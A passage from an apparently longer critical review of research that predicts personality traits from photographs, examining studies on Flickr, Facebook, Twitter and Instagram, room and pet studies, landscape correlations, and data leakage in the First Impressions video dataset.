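Segalin and colleagues suggest that galleries of favourites are a poor place to look for self-reported traits, but one of their own figures seems to conflict with this. They report agreement between self-reported and attributed traits of 0.32 to 0.55 in the earlier study, depending on the trait. If those are correlations, people who saw only the pictures matched the users' self-descriptions better than any of the models did, so the pictures must contain information that the models missed. The models could have missed it because 81 of the 82 features in the later study ignored what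 the pictures showed. The exception was the number of faces, which the researchers counted by hand. But the agreement is much higher than strangers usually reach, so the comparison is worth repeating with new users before anyone relies on it.

### Profile pictures on Facebook

Segalin and colleagues used Facebook data from far more people, 11,736 in all. They correlated people's self-reported traits with features of their profile pictures, such as the amount of each colour, the sharpness of detail and the number of faces. They published the correlations for people in the top and bottom quarters of each trait, which makes the links look somewhat stronger than they are in the whole sample. Even so, none is above 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance in a trait. Extraverts had more red (0.09), more pink (0.08) and more faces (0.07) in their pictures, and open people had fewer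 faces (−0.08).

The paper also links natural scenes to low neuroticism, which seems to match MindPics's finding for landscapes and sunsets. However, the researchers inferred the scenes from measures of texture and fine detail rather than counting landscapes. A sharp photograph of a brick wall or a knitted jumper might score much like one of a hillside on some of these measures. Their correlations with neuroticism were between −0.02 and −0.05, and a correlation of −0.05 would account for 0.25% of the variance.

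Segalin and colleagues reported their prediction results as accuracy. When they split people at the mean, their model classified 55% of them correctly for four of the traits and 56% for extraversion. When they kept only the top and bottom quarters, it classified 60% correctly for the four traits and 62% for extraversion. These percentages are easier to compare with other studies when converted to correlations.

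Suppose that predicted scores and trait scores are jointly normal and that the mean is close to the median. The formula given earlier for ranking two people then also gives the accuracy $A$ of a split down the middle:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}, \qquad r = \sin\big(\pi(0.55 - 0.5)\big) \approx 0.16$$

The outer quarters need a different step. In a normal distribution the average member of the top quarter is 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If $r$ is small, a model with that correlation puts this group on the correct side with a probability of about

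$$A \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{1.27\,r}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.5 + 0.51\,r$$

and 60% accuracy gives an $r$ of about 0.20. So the two results, which look five points apart, describe nearly the same weak relation, one that accounts for 2% to 4% of the variance. The trait scores in this sample are somewhat skewed, so the conversion is approximate. Extraversion comes out slightly higher, at 0.19 to 0.24, close to the 0.243 that Kachur and colleagues averaged from cropped faces.

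### File bytes as an accidental control

Segalin and colleagues compared four families of features. One of them, which was not designed to describe what is in the picture, records how often each byte value occurs in the image file, the file's size, and its JPEG compression settings. The table gives the accuracy of each family on the outer quarters. "Visual words" are counts of small recurring patterns of edges, and the object network is the one trained on ImageNet.

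| Features | Number | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, composition, texture, faces | 82 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Visual words | 960 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| File bytes and JPEG settings | 280 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Object network | 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| All four | 5,418 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

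The bytes, which reflect how a phone or an editing program saved the file, predicted three traits as well as colour and composition did, openness slightly worse and conscientiousness slightly better. The paper's psychological interpretations, such as the claim that extraverts choose warm colours because of a shared style, all rest on the colour and composition features. These interpretations may be right, but the features behind them predicted personality no better overall than the bytes did.

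File size depends partly on the picture, since detailed images compress less well, and the family also includes width and height. Still, it is hard to see how byte counts could reveal a plate of food or a friendly expression. They could reveal the camera, the software or the age of the upload, any of which might differ between younger and older users or between countries. A model that predicts traits from these has learned something about how people come to have certain files. There is also a more mundane explanation, which affects the object network even more.

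### Choosing features before splitting the data

Before fitting the model, Segalin and colleagues discarded every feature that did not correlate significantly with the trait. They describe this step before the division into training and test pictures, and never mention limiting it to the training pictures. They also repeated the division ten times but give a single count of selected network features for extraversion (248 in one place, 284 in another). Selecting features separately within each division would have produced ten counts. They probably used the test pictures as well as the training pictures to choose the features.

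This is a form of data leakage, and its effect can be large. As an illustration, suppose that none of the 4,096 network features had anything to do with extraversion. About 205 would still pass a 5% test by luck. If the test used all of the roughly 6,500 pictures, the same luck runs through the quarter that the researchers later held back. The squares of these lucky correlations average about 5.6/6,500, so if the features are independent of one another, their combined correlation with the trait is

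$$\sqrt{205 \times \frac{5.6}{6500}} \approx 0.42$$

Some of this is lost because the model learns its weights from only three quarters of the pictures. About 0.33 remains in the test quarter, which corresponds to 64% accuracy even without any real relation. Real network features overlap heavily, which would lower this figure, but the published result is only 60%. The same calculation for 280 unrelated features gives between 53% and 54%, so the selection step, rather than cameras or software, may also explain the score for the file bytes.

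The published correlations for the network features add to the doubt. According to the paper, about half of the 4,096 features correlate significantly with each trait, at an average strength of 0.012. But with 11,736 people, a correlation must reach 0.018 to be significant at the 5% level, even without correction for multiple tests. Averaging the larger half of the correlations from 4,096 features unrelated to the trait would also give 0.012. The number of faces has much stronger support. Its correlation of 0.07 with extraversion is more than five times what chance typically produces in a sample of 6,500.

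In their Flickr paper, Segalin and her co-authors had raised this worry about a competition to predict personality from Facebook profiles. They pointed out that the results would be overestimates if the entrants had selected features on the entire dataset.

The comparison with human raters has the same weakness. Twenty-three people judged the profile pictures of 150 users and individually averaged 60% on extraversion and 58% on neuroticism. The model reached 68% and 69% after training on the other users. If the feature selection had already included those 150 users, the model had an advantage the raters lacked. Segalin and colleagues also scored the raters one at a time, and pooling their judgments would probably have improved their scores.

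### Twitter profile pictures and traits estimated from tweets

In 2016, Liu, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues studied 66,502 Twitter users in *Analyzing Personality through Social Media Profile Picture Choice*. Because there were too many users to question, they estimated each user's traits from up to 3,200 tweets, with a text model trained on about 70,000 Facebook users who had taken a personality test. These labels are somewhat better than hashtags because they draw on a long history of writing, but they are still inferred from text, not measured directly.

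They adjusted for sex and for age, which they also estimated from the tweets. A profile picture without a face then correlated at −0.121 with conscientiousness, −0.108 with extraversion, 0.071 with neuroticism and 0.061 with openness. This group includes pets, landscapes, cartoons, and faces too small or blurred for the software to find. Smiling correlated at 0.190 with conscientiousness and 0.148 with agreeableness.

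Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on a smaller sample of 434 users who had filled in a questionnaire. Of 260 correlations, three were significant at the 1% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. They accept that none of the three can be trusted, and conclude that such work needs very large samples. The small sample explains much of this result, because a true correlation of 0.1 would be significant at the 1% level in only about three in ten samples of this size.

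There is also a problem with the large sample. For 254 of the users who took the questionnaire, Liu and colleagues could compare the two kinds of score, and they correlated at between 0.147 (agreeableness) and 0.218 (conscientiousness). Suppose that the tweet-based score is just a blurred version of the questionnaire score, with errors that have nothing to do with the picture. The correlations would then multiply, as in the hashtag example, and the link between smiling and questionnaire conscientiousness would have to be

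$$\frac{0.190}{0.218} \approx 0.87$$

No facial expression can be that informative. Even if the true denominator were 0.34, near the top of its margin of error, the result would be 0.56. So the tweets and the profile pictures must have something in common that the questionnaire hardly measures, perhaps the purpose of the account. Someone who uses Twitter for work has reason to smile in their profile picture and write politely, however organised they are at home.

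Culture might also explain these correlations. The software estimated the race of each face, and its label "Black" correlated with neuroticism scores based on tweets at −0.096, nearly as strongly as smiling did (−0.104). If the text model scores some dialects inaccurately, that could produce such a correlation, and adjusting for age and sex would not remove it.

### Food and animals on company accounts

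One set of published Instagram correlations appears to support the MindPics results. In *Personality of organizational social media accounts*, Kim (2024) found that an account's conscientiousness correlated with its share of food (0.41), indoor (0.39) and animal (0.26) pictures.

But the accounts belong to 108 start-up companies, among them Impossible Foods, Duolingo and Zoom. Their trait scores came from an IBM service that inferred personality from the text of their picture captions. A company's line of business largely determines both its captions and its pictures. A firm that sells meals will post food and write about ingredients and steps, and Yarkoni's orderly bloggers used similar vocabulary. If the IBM service learned similar word patterns, it would score such a firm as conscientious because of the recipes. Nobody has checked this, but Kim had already used the same service and the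 same 15 picture categories on two other kinds of organisation. *Personality of nonprofit organizations’ Instagram accounts* (Kim, 2022) covered 177 nonprofits, and *Personality of Public Health Organizations’ Instagram Accounts* (Kim and Lee, 2021) covered 265 health agencies and charities. The table compares their correlations with conscientiousness to those for the start-ups, with an asterisk marking significance at the 5% level.

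| Share of pictures showing | Start-ups | Nonprofits | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.255* | −0.160* | −0.132* |
| Food | 0.414* | −0.023 | 0.064 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.390* | −0.063 | 0.105 |
| People | 0.380* | −0.121 | 0.000 |
| Text | −0.494* | 0.479* | 0.188* |

The links with food, indoor scenes and people disappear outside the start-ups, and those with animals and text reverse. The reversal for text is far too large to be due to chance. Like the positions of the stars and moons in the earlier toy example, these correlations change from one dataset to another. A model trained on start-ups would learn to associate pictures of text with low conscientiousness, and would then rank nonprofits in roughly the wrong order.

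The number of tests is a further reason for caution. Kim (2024) correlated 48 picture features with five traits, 240 tests in all, and 62 were significant at the 5% level, against about 12 expected by chance. So the features as a group are related to the captions. But Kim mentions no correction for the number of tests, and a standard one would raise the threshold for a single correlation to about 0.35. Food and indoor scenes exceed that threshold, but animals do not.

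Evidence about individual people's posts is thinner. Kim cites a study of the Russian network VK by Saitov and colleagues, which linked cat photographs to low extraversion, landscapes to low agreeableness and faces to high conscientiousness. The cat result agrees with the word correlation behind MindPics, but Kim does not say how strong it is. In 2018, Ferwerda and Tkalcic analysed the content of pictures posted by 193 Instagram users. In a sample of that size, only correlations above about 0.14 are significant. Links as weak as those in the Facebook profile pictures would usually not reach significance, and any that did would look stronger than they are.

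### From one platform to another

A link between pictures and traits would be more convincing if it held for the same people on a different site. *Cross-platform and cross-interaction study of user personality based on images* (Riahi Samani, Guntuku and colleagues, 2018) examined 334 people who used both Twitter and Flickr, using the pictures they had posted, liked and chosen for their profiles on each site. Their trait scores again came from the text of their tweets.

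Pictures posted on Twitter and Flickr predicted the tweet-based scores about equally well, apart from conscientiousness, where Flickr did better. This counts against the simplest objection, that the pictures merely illustrate the tweets. If they did, Twitter should have had an advantage, because a tweet about dinner may well come with a photograph of it. Something about these people was visible on both sites, but it need not have been their personality. Age, sex, occupation and country also stay the same from one site to another, and the researchers leave the question of what pictures add beyond such background facts to future work.

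They also did not test whether the same content, such as food or cats, is linked to the same traits on both sites. They fitted a separate model for each site and compared the models' performance. To test this, they would have to train a model on Twitter pictures and apply it unchanged to Flickr pictures.

They ran one test of transfer between datasets, training models on the 334 people with tweet-based labels and testing them on the self-reported traits of PsychoFlickr users in the top and bottom quarters of scores. These models did about as well as models trained on the PsychoFlickr questionnaires. That is encouraging for the use of text as an easy source of labels, but the comparison was a weak test. Self-reported traits in PsychoFlickr are hard to predict from pictures by any method, and two models that are both slightly better than guessing will get similar results.

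Riahi Samani and colleagues also compared ways of describing a picture, again using the PsychoFlickr users and their self-reported traits. One was a set of 1,299 tags from a commercial service that names what a picture shows, and another was the 4,096 internal values of an object-recognition network. For pictures the users had posted, the tags predicted conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness about as well as the network did, and both were generally better than colour. This is some of the most direct evidence that everyday content carries whatever signal there is, since the network's results on these traits can be explained without assuming that it detects anything subtler than the subjects of the pictures. The network was slightly better on openness and neuroticism, so style may matter a little for those traits.

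### Chance, age, sex and country

The table shows how many correlations researchers tested in three of these datasets and how many met the significance threshold, which was 1% for Twitter and 5% for the other two.

| Dataset | Source of the trait scores | Tested | Passed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsychoFlickr | strangers who saw the pictures | 410 | 199 | 20.5 |
| Start-ups | captions of the pictures | 240 | 62 | 12 |
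| PsychoFlickr | questionnaire | 410 | 34 | 20.5 |
| Twitter, small sample | questionnaire | 260 | 3 | 2.6 |

Studies find many correlations between photos and personality when the trait scores were inferred from the pictures or the accompanying text, but only about as many as would be expected by chance when people described themselves. Even the 34 correlations in PsychoFlickr are weak evidence, because many of the features measure nearly the same thing, so a chance correlation with brightness comes with several others.

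Chance is least likely to explain the correlations with the number of faces in Facebook profile pictures, but sex and age can also create correlations, because they affect both pictures and questionnaire answers. On Twitter, being female correlated at 0.229 with smiling in the profile picture, more than any trait did. If sex also correlates at 0.2 with some trait, the two links together produce a correlation of about 0.05 between smiling and that trait, even if personality has no effect on smiling. Most of the published Facebook correlations are no larger than that, and Segalin and colleagues do not report adjusting them for age or sex.

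Country and platform can have the same effect. Half of the PsychoFlickr users were Italian and the rest came from 36 other countries. If people in different countries answer questionnaires differently and also like different pictures, the differences would look like a link between taste and personality. All the users paid for a photography site, and they rated themselves unusually high on openness, perhaps because many think of photography as an art. A taste for carefully composed pictures without people may go with openness in this group but be only weakly related to personality among people who photograph their children with their phones.

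Researchers can adjust for such background facts if they have collected them, but PsychoFlickr has ages for only 44 of its 300 users.

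## Whether possessions and places reveal personality

Personality psychologists have tested what strangers can learn about people from their belongings, without using photographs or image models. If strangers can judge someone's personality from a bedroom when its owner is out, then an image model that responds to the room behind a face may be using real evidence of personality.

### Brunswik's lens model

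In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a way to analyse such judgements, now called the lens model. A trait can't be seen directly, but it loosely affects many visible signs, and a judge combines those signs into an estimate, much as a lens gathers scattered rays. Each sign has a cue validity, which is how strongly it is linked to the measured trait, and a cue use, which is how much the judge relies on it. The judge is accurate only where the two match.

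Let $v_i$ be the validity of sign $i$ and $u_i$ the judge's use of it, both expressed as correlations. If the signs are unrelated to one another, and nothing else connects the judgement with the trait, the accuracy of the judge is

$$r = \sum_i v_i u_i$$

Suppose a hypothetical judge estimates openness from two signs, varied books and bright colours. The books have a validity of 0.4 and a use of 0.5, while the colours have a validity of 0 and a use of 0.6. The judge's accuracy is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.6 = 0.20$. A judge who ignored the colours and relied entirely on the books would reach 0.40, the highest accuracy possible from the books alone.

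Training a model on self-reported traits brings its reliance on each sign closer to how well that sign predicts the traits in the training data, whereas training it on traits attributed by strangers brings its reliance closer to theirs, as with the muted colours on Flickr.

### Strangers in offices and bedrooms

In *A Room With a Cue* (2002), Gosling, Ko and colleagues applied the lens model to 94 offices and 83 bedrooms. They covered photographs of the occupants and anything bearing their names, then sent in strangers (eight for the offices, seven for the bedrooms) to rate the absent occupants on the Big Five. They compared the strangers' average ratings with ratings by the occupants themselves and people who knew them. They also recorded features of each room, such as clutter, decoration and the variety of books, to find out which the strangers had relied on and which were related to the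 occupants' traits.

The table gives the correlation between the strangers' ratings and the occupants' traits. Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism.

| Trait | Offices | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Emotional stability | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Agreeableness | −0.04 | 0.20 |

Strangers judged openness most accurately by far. They took distinctive rooms and varied reading matter as signs of it, and open people did own a wider variety of books. For conscientiousness they relied on tidiness, again with some success. They failed to judge agreeableness from offices. They seem to have assumed that people with cheerful, well-kept rooms were kind, but a pleasant office did not predict a kind occupant.

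A room often reveals its occupant's sex or race, and the researchers found that stereotypes about both partly explained the strangers' ratings and some of their accuracy. A stereotype helps strangers judge a trait when the groups really do differ on it, as women and men do on average in neuroticism, but it doesn't help them judge how one woman differs from another.

The accuracy of 0.65 for openness is higher than almost anything image models have achieved on self-reported traits. But it comes from about eighty rooms, so its margin of error runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.76, and the occupants were students and recent graduates. It also reflects the pooled opinion of seven people who had stood in the room, while a webcam shows perhaps two square metres of it.

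### Deliberate signals and traces of behaviour

Gosling, Ko and colleagues distinguish two ways a room can come to reflect its occupant's personality. Identity claims are deliberate signals about who someone is, aimed either at visitors, like a poster on an office door, or at the owner, like a keepsake turned towards the desk. Behavioural residue is the traces of what someone has done, such as ticket stubs, a wet snowboard or a pile of unopened post.

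A bookshelf can show both how its owner wants to be seen and how they behave. In an interview for Big Think's *What Our Personal Spaces Can't Hide*, Gosling recommends checking whether the books look thumbed and have notes in the margins, which shows how the owner uses them. Learned books in the living room and trashy ones in the bedroom suggest that the owner wants to look intellectual but reads something else.

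A photograph loses much of this evidence. Viewers can't read the marginal notes in books on a shelf three metres behind a speaker, and a single picture can't reveal a discrepancy between two rooms. The photographer also chooses the angle and may tidy up first, which removes traces of behaviour and leaves mostly deliberate signals. Signals are still evidence, since wanting to seem well read is a fact about a person. But they show what someone values better than what they habitually do, and conscientiousness is largely about habits.

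### Dog people and cat people

*Personalities of Self-Identified "Dog People" and "Cat People"*, by Gosling, Sandy and Potter, is the largest direct comparison of dog and cat lovers on the Big Five. For six days in April 2009, visitors to a personality-test website answered an extra question at the end about whether they were dog or cat people. Of 4,565 people, 2,088 chose dog person, 527 cat person, 1,264 both and 686 neither.

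Dog people were more extraverted than cat people, by 0.40 standard deviations. They were also more agreeable (0.33) and conscientious (0.27), less neurotic (0.30) and less open (0.27). All five differences held among both men and women.

Earlier studies disagreed about how dog people and cat people differ. Some found no difference in extraversion or neuroticism, while a 1998 study that Gosling co-wrote found a difference only in neuroticism. According to Gosling and colleagues, the median study in that literature had 163 participants. With four dog people to every cat person, a study of that size would detect a difference of 0.40 only slightly more than half the time, so the null results are weak evidence against a real difference.

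A difference of 0.40 is large by the standards of this subject, but it says little about any one person. Suppose that scores are normally distributed, with the same spread in both groups, and that there are as many cat people as dog people. The median of the combined group then lies halfway between the two averages, 0.20 standard deviations above the average cat person. The chance that a cat person falls below it is

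$$P = \Phi\left(\tfrac{0.40}{2}\right) = \Phi(0.20) \approx 0.58$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. Someone who guesses that every cat person is on the quiet side will be right about 58 times in 100, and a coin would be right 50 times. With the actual four-to-one ratio the median moves closer to the dog people's average. About 63% of cat people are then below it, but so are 47% of dog people.

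In that sample, the difference is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16 between extraversion and being a dog person rather than a cat person. Yarkoni's correlation between extraversion and the word "cats" was −0.20. Two quite different methods give the same direction and a similar size, which suggests that the link behind the MindPics cats is not limited to bloggers.

The MindPics finding that pets of any kind marked high neuroticism has less support. Cat people were more neurotic than dog people, who were four times as common, so what a pet indicates about neuroticism depends on the animal. A network that responded to fur in general would mix two groups that differ in opposite directions.

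All these figures concern how people describe themselves, and a "cat person" may own no cat. *Pawsitively sad*, a study of how people respond to animals' distress calls, notes that few studies look at actual owners. *Unleashing the Personality Divide* (Baines and Oliva, 2024) surveyed 321 Australians and adjusted for age and gender. Its title mentions greater resilience in dog owners and greater neuroticism in cat owners, but not extraversion, which showed the widest gap in the larger study. A later survey of preferences by Mikel Delgado, described in Popular Science's *What being a cat or dog person says about you*, again found cat people more neurotic and open and dog people more extraverted and agreeable. Neuroticism is therefore the most consistent difference across the newer studies, and extraversion may have more to do with preference than with ownership.

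Pet ownership also depends on many things besides temperament. In a survey of 42,044 Californians, Saunders, Parast and colleagues (*Exploring the differences between pet and non-pet owners*, 2017) found that owners and non-owners differed in gender, age, race, income and living arrangements. An Australian study, *Dog, cat, bird, fish, and other pet ownership and mortality*, found that owners had higher incomes and were more likely to own their homes and to live outside the major cities. In German surveys of 15,559 people, reported in *Self-reported frequency of handwashing among pet and non-pet owners in different situations*, 31% of pet owners had children under 16 at home, compared with 19% of non-owners, and owners were less likely to have a higher education. A dog in a picture may therefore reflect its owner's housing or family rather than their personality.

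### Healthy eating and conscientiousness

Food has a better-established link to a personality trait than pets or landscapes do. Bogg and Roberts (2004), in *Conscientiousness and Health-Related Behaviors*, combined 194 studies of conscientiousness and habits that affect mortality. The average correlation between conscientiousness and unhealthy eating was −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variance. The correlations with drug use and heavy drinking were stronger, at −0.28 and −0.25.

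*Conscientiousness and fruit and vegetable consumption* describes research by de Bruijn, Brug and Van Lenthe in which conscientious people ate more fruit, and their attitudes, intentions and planning accounted for the relation. This mechanism is plausible because deciding to eat better and planning for it are conscientious behaviors.

Results from smaller studies are less consistent. *Personality and weight management in adults with type 2 diabetes*, a systematic review, found only three studies that related the Big Five to a healthy diet, and two of them reported a moderate positive link with conscientiousness. In *Personality Determinants of Diet Health Quality among an Elite Group*, a study of Polish team athletes, neuroticism, extraversion and agreeableness predicted diet quality, but conscientiousness did not. Conscientiousness may matter less where a team and its coaches organise the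 meals. The study also deserves some suspicion, because personality accounts for more than 88% of the variance in diet quality in its regressions even though most of the separate correlations were weak. This combination often results from fitting many scales to few people.

Eating vegetables is also linked to traits other than conscientiousness. The athletes who ate more of them were more extraverted and less neurotic. *Personality and Dietary Intake*, a Finnish cohort study, cites earlier work that connects a Mediterranean diet, rich in vegetables and fish, with low neuroticism and openness. *The Role of Personality Traits in Young Adult Fruit and Vegetable Consumption* notes that women eat more fruit and vegetables than men. Women also score slightly higher on conscientiousness. So if a network raises only its conscientiousness score for a plate of salad, the change reflects its labels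 more than the research on diet.

These studies asked people what they usually eat, but people may photograph food they rarely eat. Someone who eats salad every day has little reason to photograph it, while someone who has just started a diet might. The correlation of −0.13 would apply to photographs only if people photographed a representative sample of their meals, and the many pictures of restaurant dinners and birthday cakes suggest that they don't.

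### Mountains, coasts and cities

In five studies, Oishi and colleagues tested the idea that introverts like mountains (abstract quoted in Bownds, 2015, *Introverts prefer mountains*). The first three used students, and the fourth found that residents of mountainous American states were more introverted than residents of flat ones. In the fifth, the researchers sent people either to a flat, open area or to a secluded, wooded one. The surroundings did not make anyone more introverted, but introverts were happier in the secluded place. This suggests that people are drawn to scenery that suits them, a link that could make a landscape photograph informative about personality.

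Later studies have used much larger samples to test whether people's traits match the places where they live. Götz, Stieger and colleagues, in *Physical topography is associated with human personality*, used questionnaires from 3,387,014 Americans and measured how much the elevation varies within twenty miles of each person's ZIP code. They adjusted for age, sex, education, race, social class, income, population density and latitude. People in more mountainous areas were less extraverted, but only by 0.006 standard deviations for each standard deviation of mountainousness. If that coefficient were a plain correlation, guessing which of two people is more extraverted from how mountainous their areas are would be right 50.2% of the time. The largest effect was on openness, at 0.034, and the effect on neuroticism was −0.013.

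Their data also limit how much any home landscape could reveal. Only 0.64% of the variance in extraversion is between ZIP codes, and the rest is between people within the same one. Even someone who knew everything that distinguishes one ZIP code from another could therefore predict extraversion with a correlation of no more than $\sqrt{0.0064} = 0.08$. For openness, the share is 2.67% and the maximum correlation is 0.16. Götz and colleagues call their effects quite small but argue that such differences add up over hundreds of thousands of people. That may well be true for regions, but it doesn't help in judging one person from one picture.

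The direction of the effects also varies within the United States. In the eastern half of the sample, roughly east of Chicago, mountainousness had no significant relation to extraversion, and its relation to neuroticism changed from negative to positive. The effect on openness was about a tenth of its size in the West. The researchers suggest that the western pattern comes more from the culture of the old frontier, which attracted independent-minded settlers, than from the terrain. Michele Gelfand, a psychologist who studies cultural norms, told Scientific American that the idea needs testing in other mountainous places before anyone makes broader claims. If the frontier explanation is right, a model that learned "mountains mean low neuroticism" from pictures taken in Colorado would have learned a shortcut that fails in the Appalachians.

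*The lay of the land* (Militaru, Serapio‐García and colleagues, 2023) examined land cover instead of elevation. It used 2,690,878 questionnaires from the same internet project as Götz and colleagues, so the two studies share many participants and cannot count as independent confirmation. Openness correlated at 0.083 with the share of built-up land in a person's ZIP code and at −0.077 with farmland, the strongest links with landscape for any trait. Neuroticism correlated at 0.013 with forest and at −0.013 with built-up land, so if anything people in more forested areas were very slightly more neurotic, contrary to what the MindPics network's landscapes would suggest.

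Extraversion gave the clearest null result. Earlier experiments had found that extraverts choose places near the ocean when they want company, and Militaru and colleagues predicted before the analysis that extraverts would also be more likely to live near water. The correlation with ocean was 0.001, and no type of land cover had a correlation as large as 0.01 in either direction. Their satellite measure misses ZIP codes that only border the sea, but when they added a list of coastal ZIP codes, living on the coast was reliably linked to the other four traits and not to extraversion. Extraversion appears to be related to wanting to be by the sea but almost unrelated to living there, presumably because jobs, families and house prices determine where most people live.

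For comparison, age correlated at 0.212 with conscientiousness in the same data, and being female correlated at 0.204 with neuroticism. Both correlations are more than twice as strong as the strongest one for landscapes. A model that could estimate only age and sex from a face would probably predict personality better than one that could identify any landscape behind it.

### From owning to photographing to posting

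The room studies support the view that objects are legitimate evidence of personality. Varied books had some validity as a sign of openness before anyone trained a network on them, and strangers who relied on them were judging well. It would be inconsistent to credit a human visitor with insight for this inference but accuse a network of cheating when it does the same. On this view, if the network makes a mistake, it is in giving the books too much or too little weight. A similar argument applies to cats and vegetables, whose correlations with personality are around 0.15.

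Against this, every one of those validities belongs to owning, eating or preferring something. A picture reaches a model only after someone has also photographed the thing and chosen to post the result, and each step has its own causes. The ocean results show how a link can vanish between one step and the next. Posting can have the same effect on the cats. Take the 58% of cat people who fall below the median in extraversion, and suppose that 10% of them post a picture of a cat in a given month, compared with 14% of the more outgoing cat people, who post more of everything. These posting rates are invented. Among the people whose cat pictures appear online, the share below the median is then

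$$\frac{0.58 \times 0.10}{0.58 \times 0.10 + 0.42 \times 0.14} \approx 0.50$$

If outgoing cat owners post more cat photos than introverted ones do, a cat photo can lose all its validity as a sign of introversion, even though cat owners are as introverted as before. The photo would be a better sign than questionnaires suggest if introverted owners posted more. Posting rates probably differ between platforms and age groups, which may be one reason correlations between posted content and traits have been so inconsistent.

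The second argument seems stronger for photographs. Their content can still be evidence, but the validity of each sign has to be measured again in the kind of picture the model will receive, using pictures from people whose traits are known. The findings on rooms and pets are a good reason to expect some signal in such pictures, but they don't establish how strong it is or, for weak signs such as mountains, even its direction.

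The usefulness of a cue also depends on what the person using it already knows. In Militaru and colleagues' data, education correlated at 0.124 with openness and at 0.195 with conscientiousness, partly because many of the participants were still at school. A full bookshelf probably indicates education as well as curiosity, and both are useful to a researcher with no other information. An employer already knows the applicant's degree from the CV, so the bookshelf would help only if it indicated something about personality that the degree didn't.

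Books in a picture are a sign of openness because the person bought them over the years and kept them. That isn't true of a bookshelf in a virtual background, or of one that testers added behind an applicant to see whether a hiring product's scores would change. A model that raises its openness score because of such a shelf is relying on a cue with no validity.

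## Experiments that separate the person from the background

In the bedroom study, strangers judged absent occupants by their rooms. A background-only test gives a network a similar task. Researchers remove the face or the whole person from the images, train a network on what is left, and measure how well it still predicts the labels. Most of these tests use First Impressions, a set of YouTube clips that crowd workers labeled with the traits they attributed to the speakers. If the network predicts these labels well, the background contains information about what strangers thought of the speakers.

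### The First Impressions clips

In *ChaLearn LAP 2016*, Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe building a competition dataset. They preferred question-and-answer videos, in which one person talks to the camera and little moves behind them. Software cut the videos into 15-second clips with exactly one face in view, and people removed clips with problems such as poor sound or advertising. The final 10,000 clips came from 3,060 videos on 2,764 YouTube channels, with at most six clips per video.

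The crowd workers were told to imagine they were human-resources specialists screening job candidates. An unmade bed in the background may well have influenced their choice of which of two people looked more organized, but the form did not record their reasons.

Backgrounds can also be related to the labels through stereotypes. In *Person Perception Biases Exposed*, Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the roughly 345,000 original comparisons, each judged by one worker. Workers more often saw women than men as open, and older men than younger men as conscientious. Converting the comparisons into scores widened the gaps between men and women. "Makeup", "beauty" and "fashion" are among the most common keywords of the source videos, so a dressing table behind the speaker may indicate the speaker's sex, and a network could use it to predict ratings shaped by the workers' stereotypes.

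### Early evidence that backgrounds matter

*Combining Deep Facial and Ambient Features for First Impression Estimation*, a competition entry by Gürpınar, Kaya and Salah, used two descriptions of each clip. A network trained on facial expressions summarised the face over the whole clip, and an object-recognition network described the scene in the first frame. On the accuracy scale used for these clips, giving every clip the same answer scores about 0.88. The scene description scored 0.890, the face description 0.902 and the two together 0.904.

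Adding the scene cut the average error from 0.098 to 0.096, about 2%. The gain was largest for conscientiousness and openness (0.003 each), which a room could plausibly reveal, and absent for extraversion. But the "scene" was the entire frame, including the speaker's face and body, so the gain may not have come from the room. A different description of the face, based on its texture, scored 0.903 without any scene. Pérez Principi, Palmero and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* that this description did better than face and scene combined for neuroticism.

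Two other groups analyzed networks that had already been trained. In *Visualizing Apparent Personality Analysis with Deep Residual Networks*, Güçlütürk, Güçlü and colleagues (2017) covered small parts of a frame and measured how much the predictions changed. The face had the most influence, but background objects also had some in certain videos. In *Deep Bimodal Regression of Apparent Personality Traits from Short Video Sequences*, the competition winners, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2017), trained their networks on whole frames and scored 0.913. Their analysis of image regions also suggested that the background mattered, but according to Ras and colleagues it covered only 12 random frames.

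### Rooms that appear in both training and test clips

Ras and colleagues found a more serious problem, which affects all of these studies to some degree. In the official division of the data, 83% of the test clips came from the same videos as 46% of the training clips. This data leakage may also have raised the MindPics scores.

A random division of the clips is enough to produce this overlap. The organisers used 60% of the clips for training, 20% for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 20% for testing. If a video supplied $k$ clips, the chance that a given test clip has at least one sibling in the training set is about

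$$1 - 0.4^{\,k-1}$$

If clips are split at random, the chance that a test clip has a sibling (another clip from the same video) in the training set is 60% for a video with two clips and 99% for one with six. The average over all clips is 84%, based on the number of clips each video supplied. The same calculation gives 48% for training clips with a sibling in the test set. Both averages are close to what Ras and colleagues counted, so dividing the data by clip instead of by video is enough to explain the leakage.

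The overlap was already visible in the video counts published by Gürpınar and colleagues. They list 2,624 source videos for the training clips, 1,484 for validation and 1,455 for testing, and give the total as 5,563. The dataset has only 3,060 videos, so many of them were in two or three of the sets.

Leakage is likely to exaggerate the importance of backgrounds in particular. A speaker's expression changes from one clip to the next, but the wall behind them usually doesn't, so a network can easily use the wall to recognise the video and recall its label. If a network did this, an occlusion map of a test clip would show that the background mattered, even if rooms didn't help it make predictions about new people.

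The size of the leakage effect is hard to judge. Gürpınar and colleagues' combined model scored 0.904 on speakers it had not seen and 0.909 on the official test set. Leakage could account for the difference, though training on more clips could have contributed. The small gain from the scene description appeared in the test on unseen speakers. If the researchers kept the speakers apart as they describe, shared videos cannot explain that gain, and the face and body in the frame are the more likely cause.

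### Faces, backgrounds and whole frames compared

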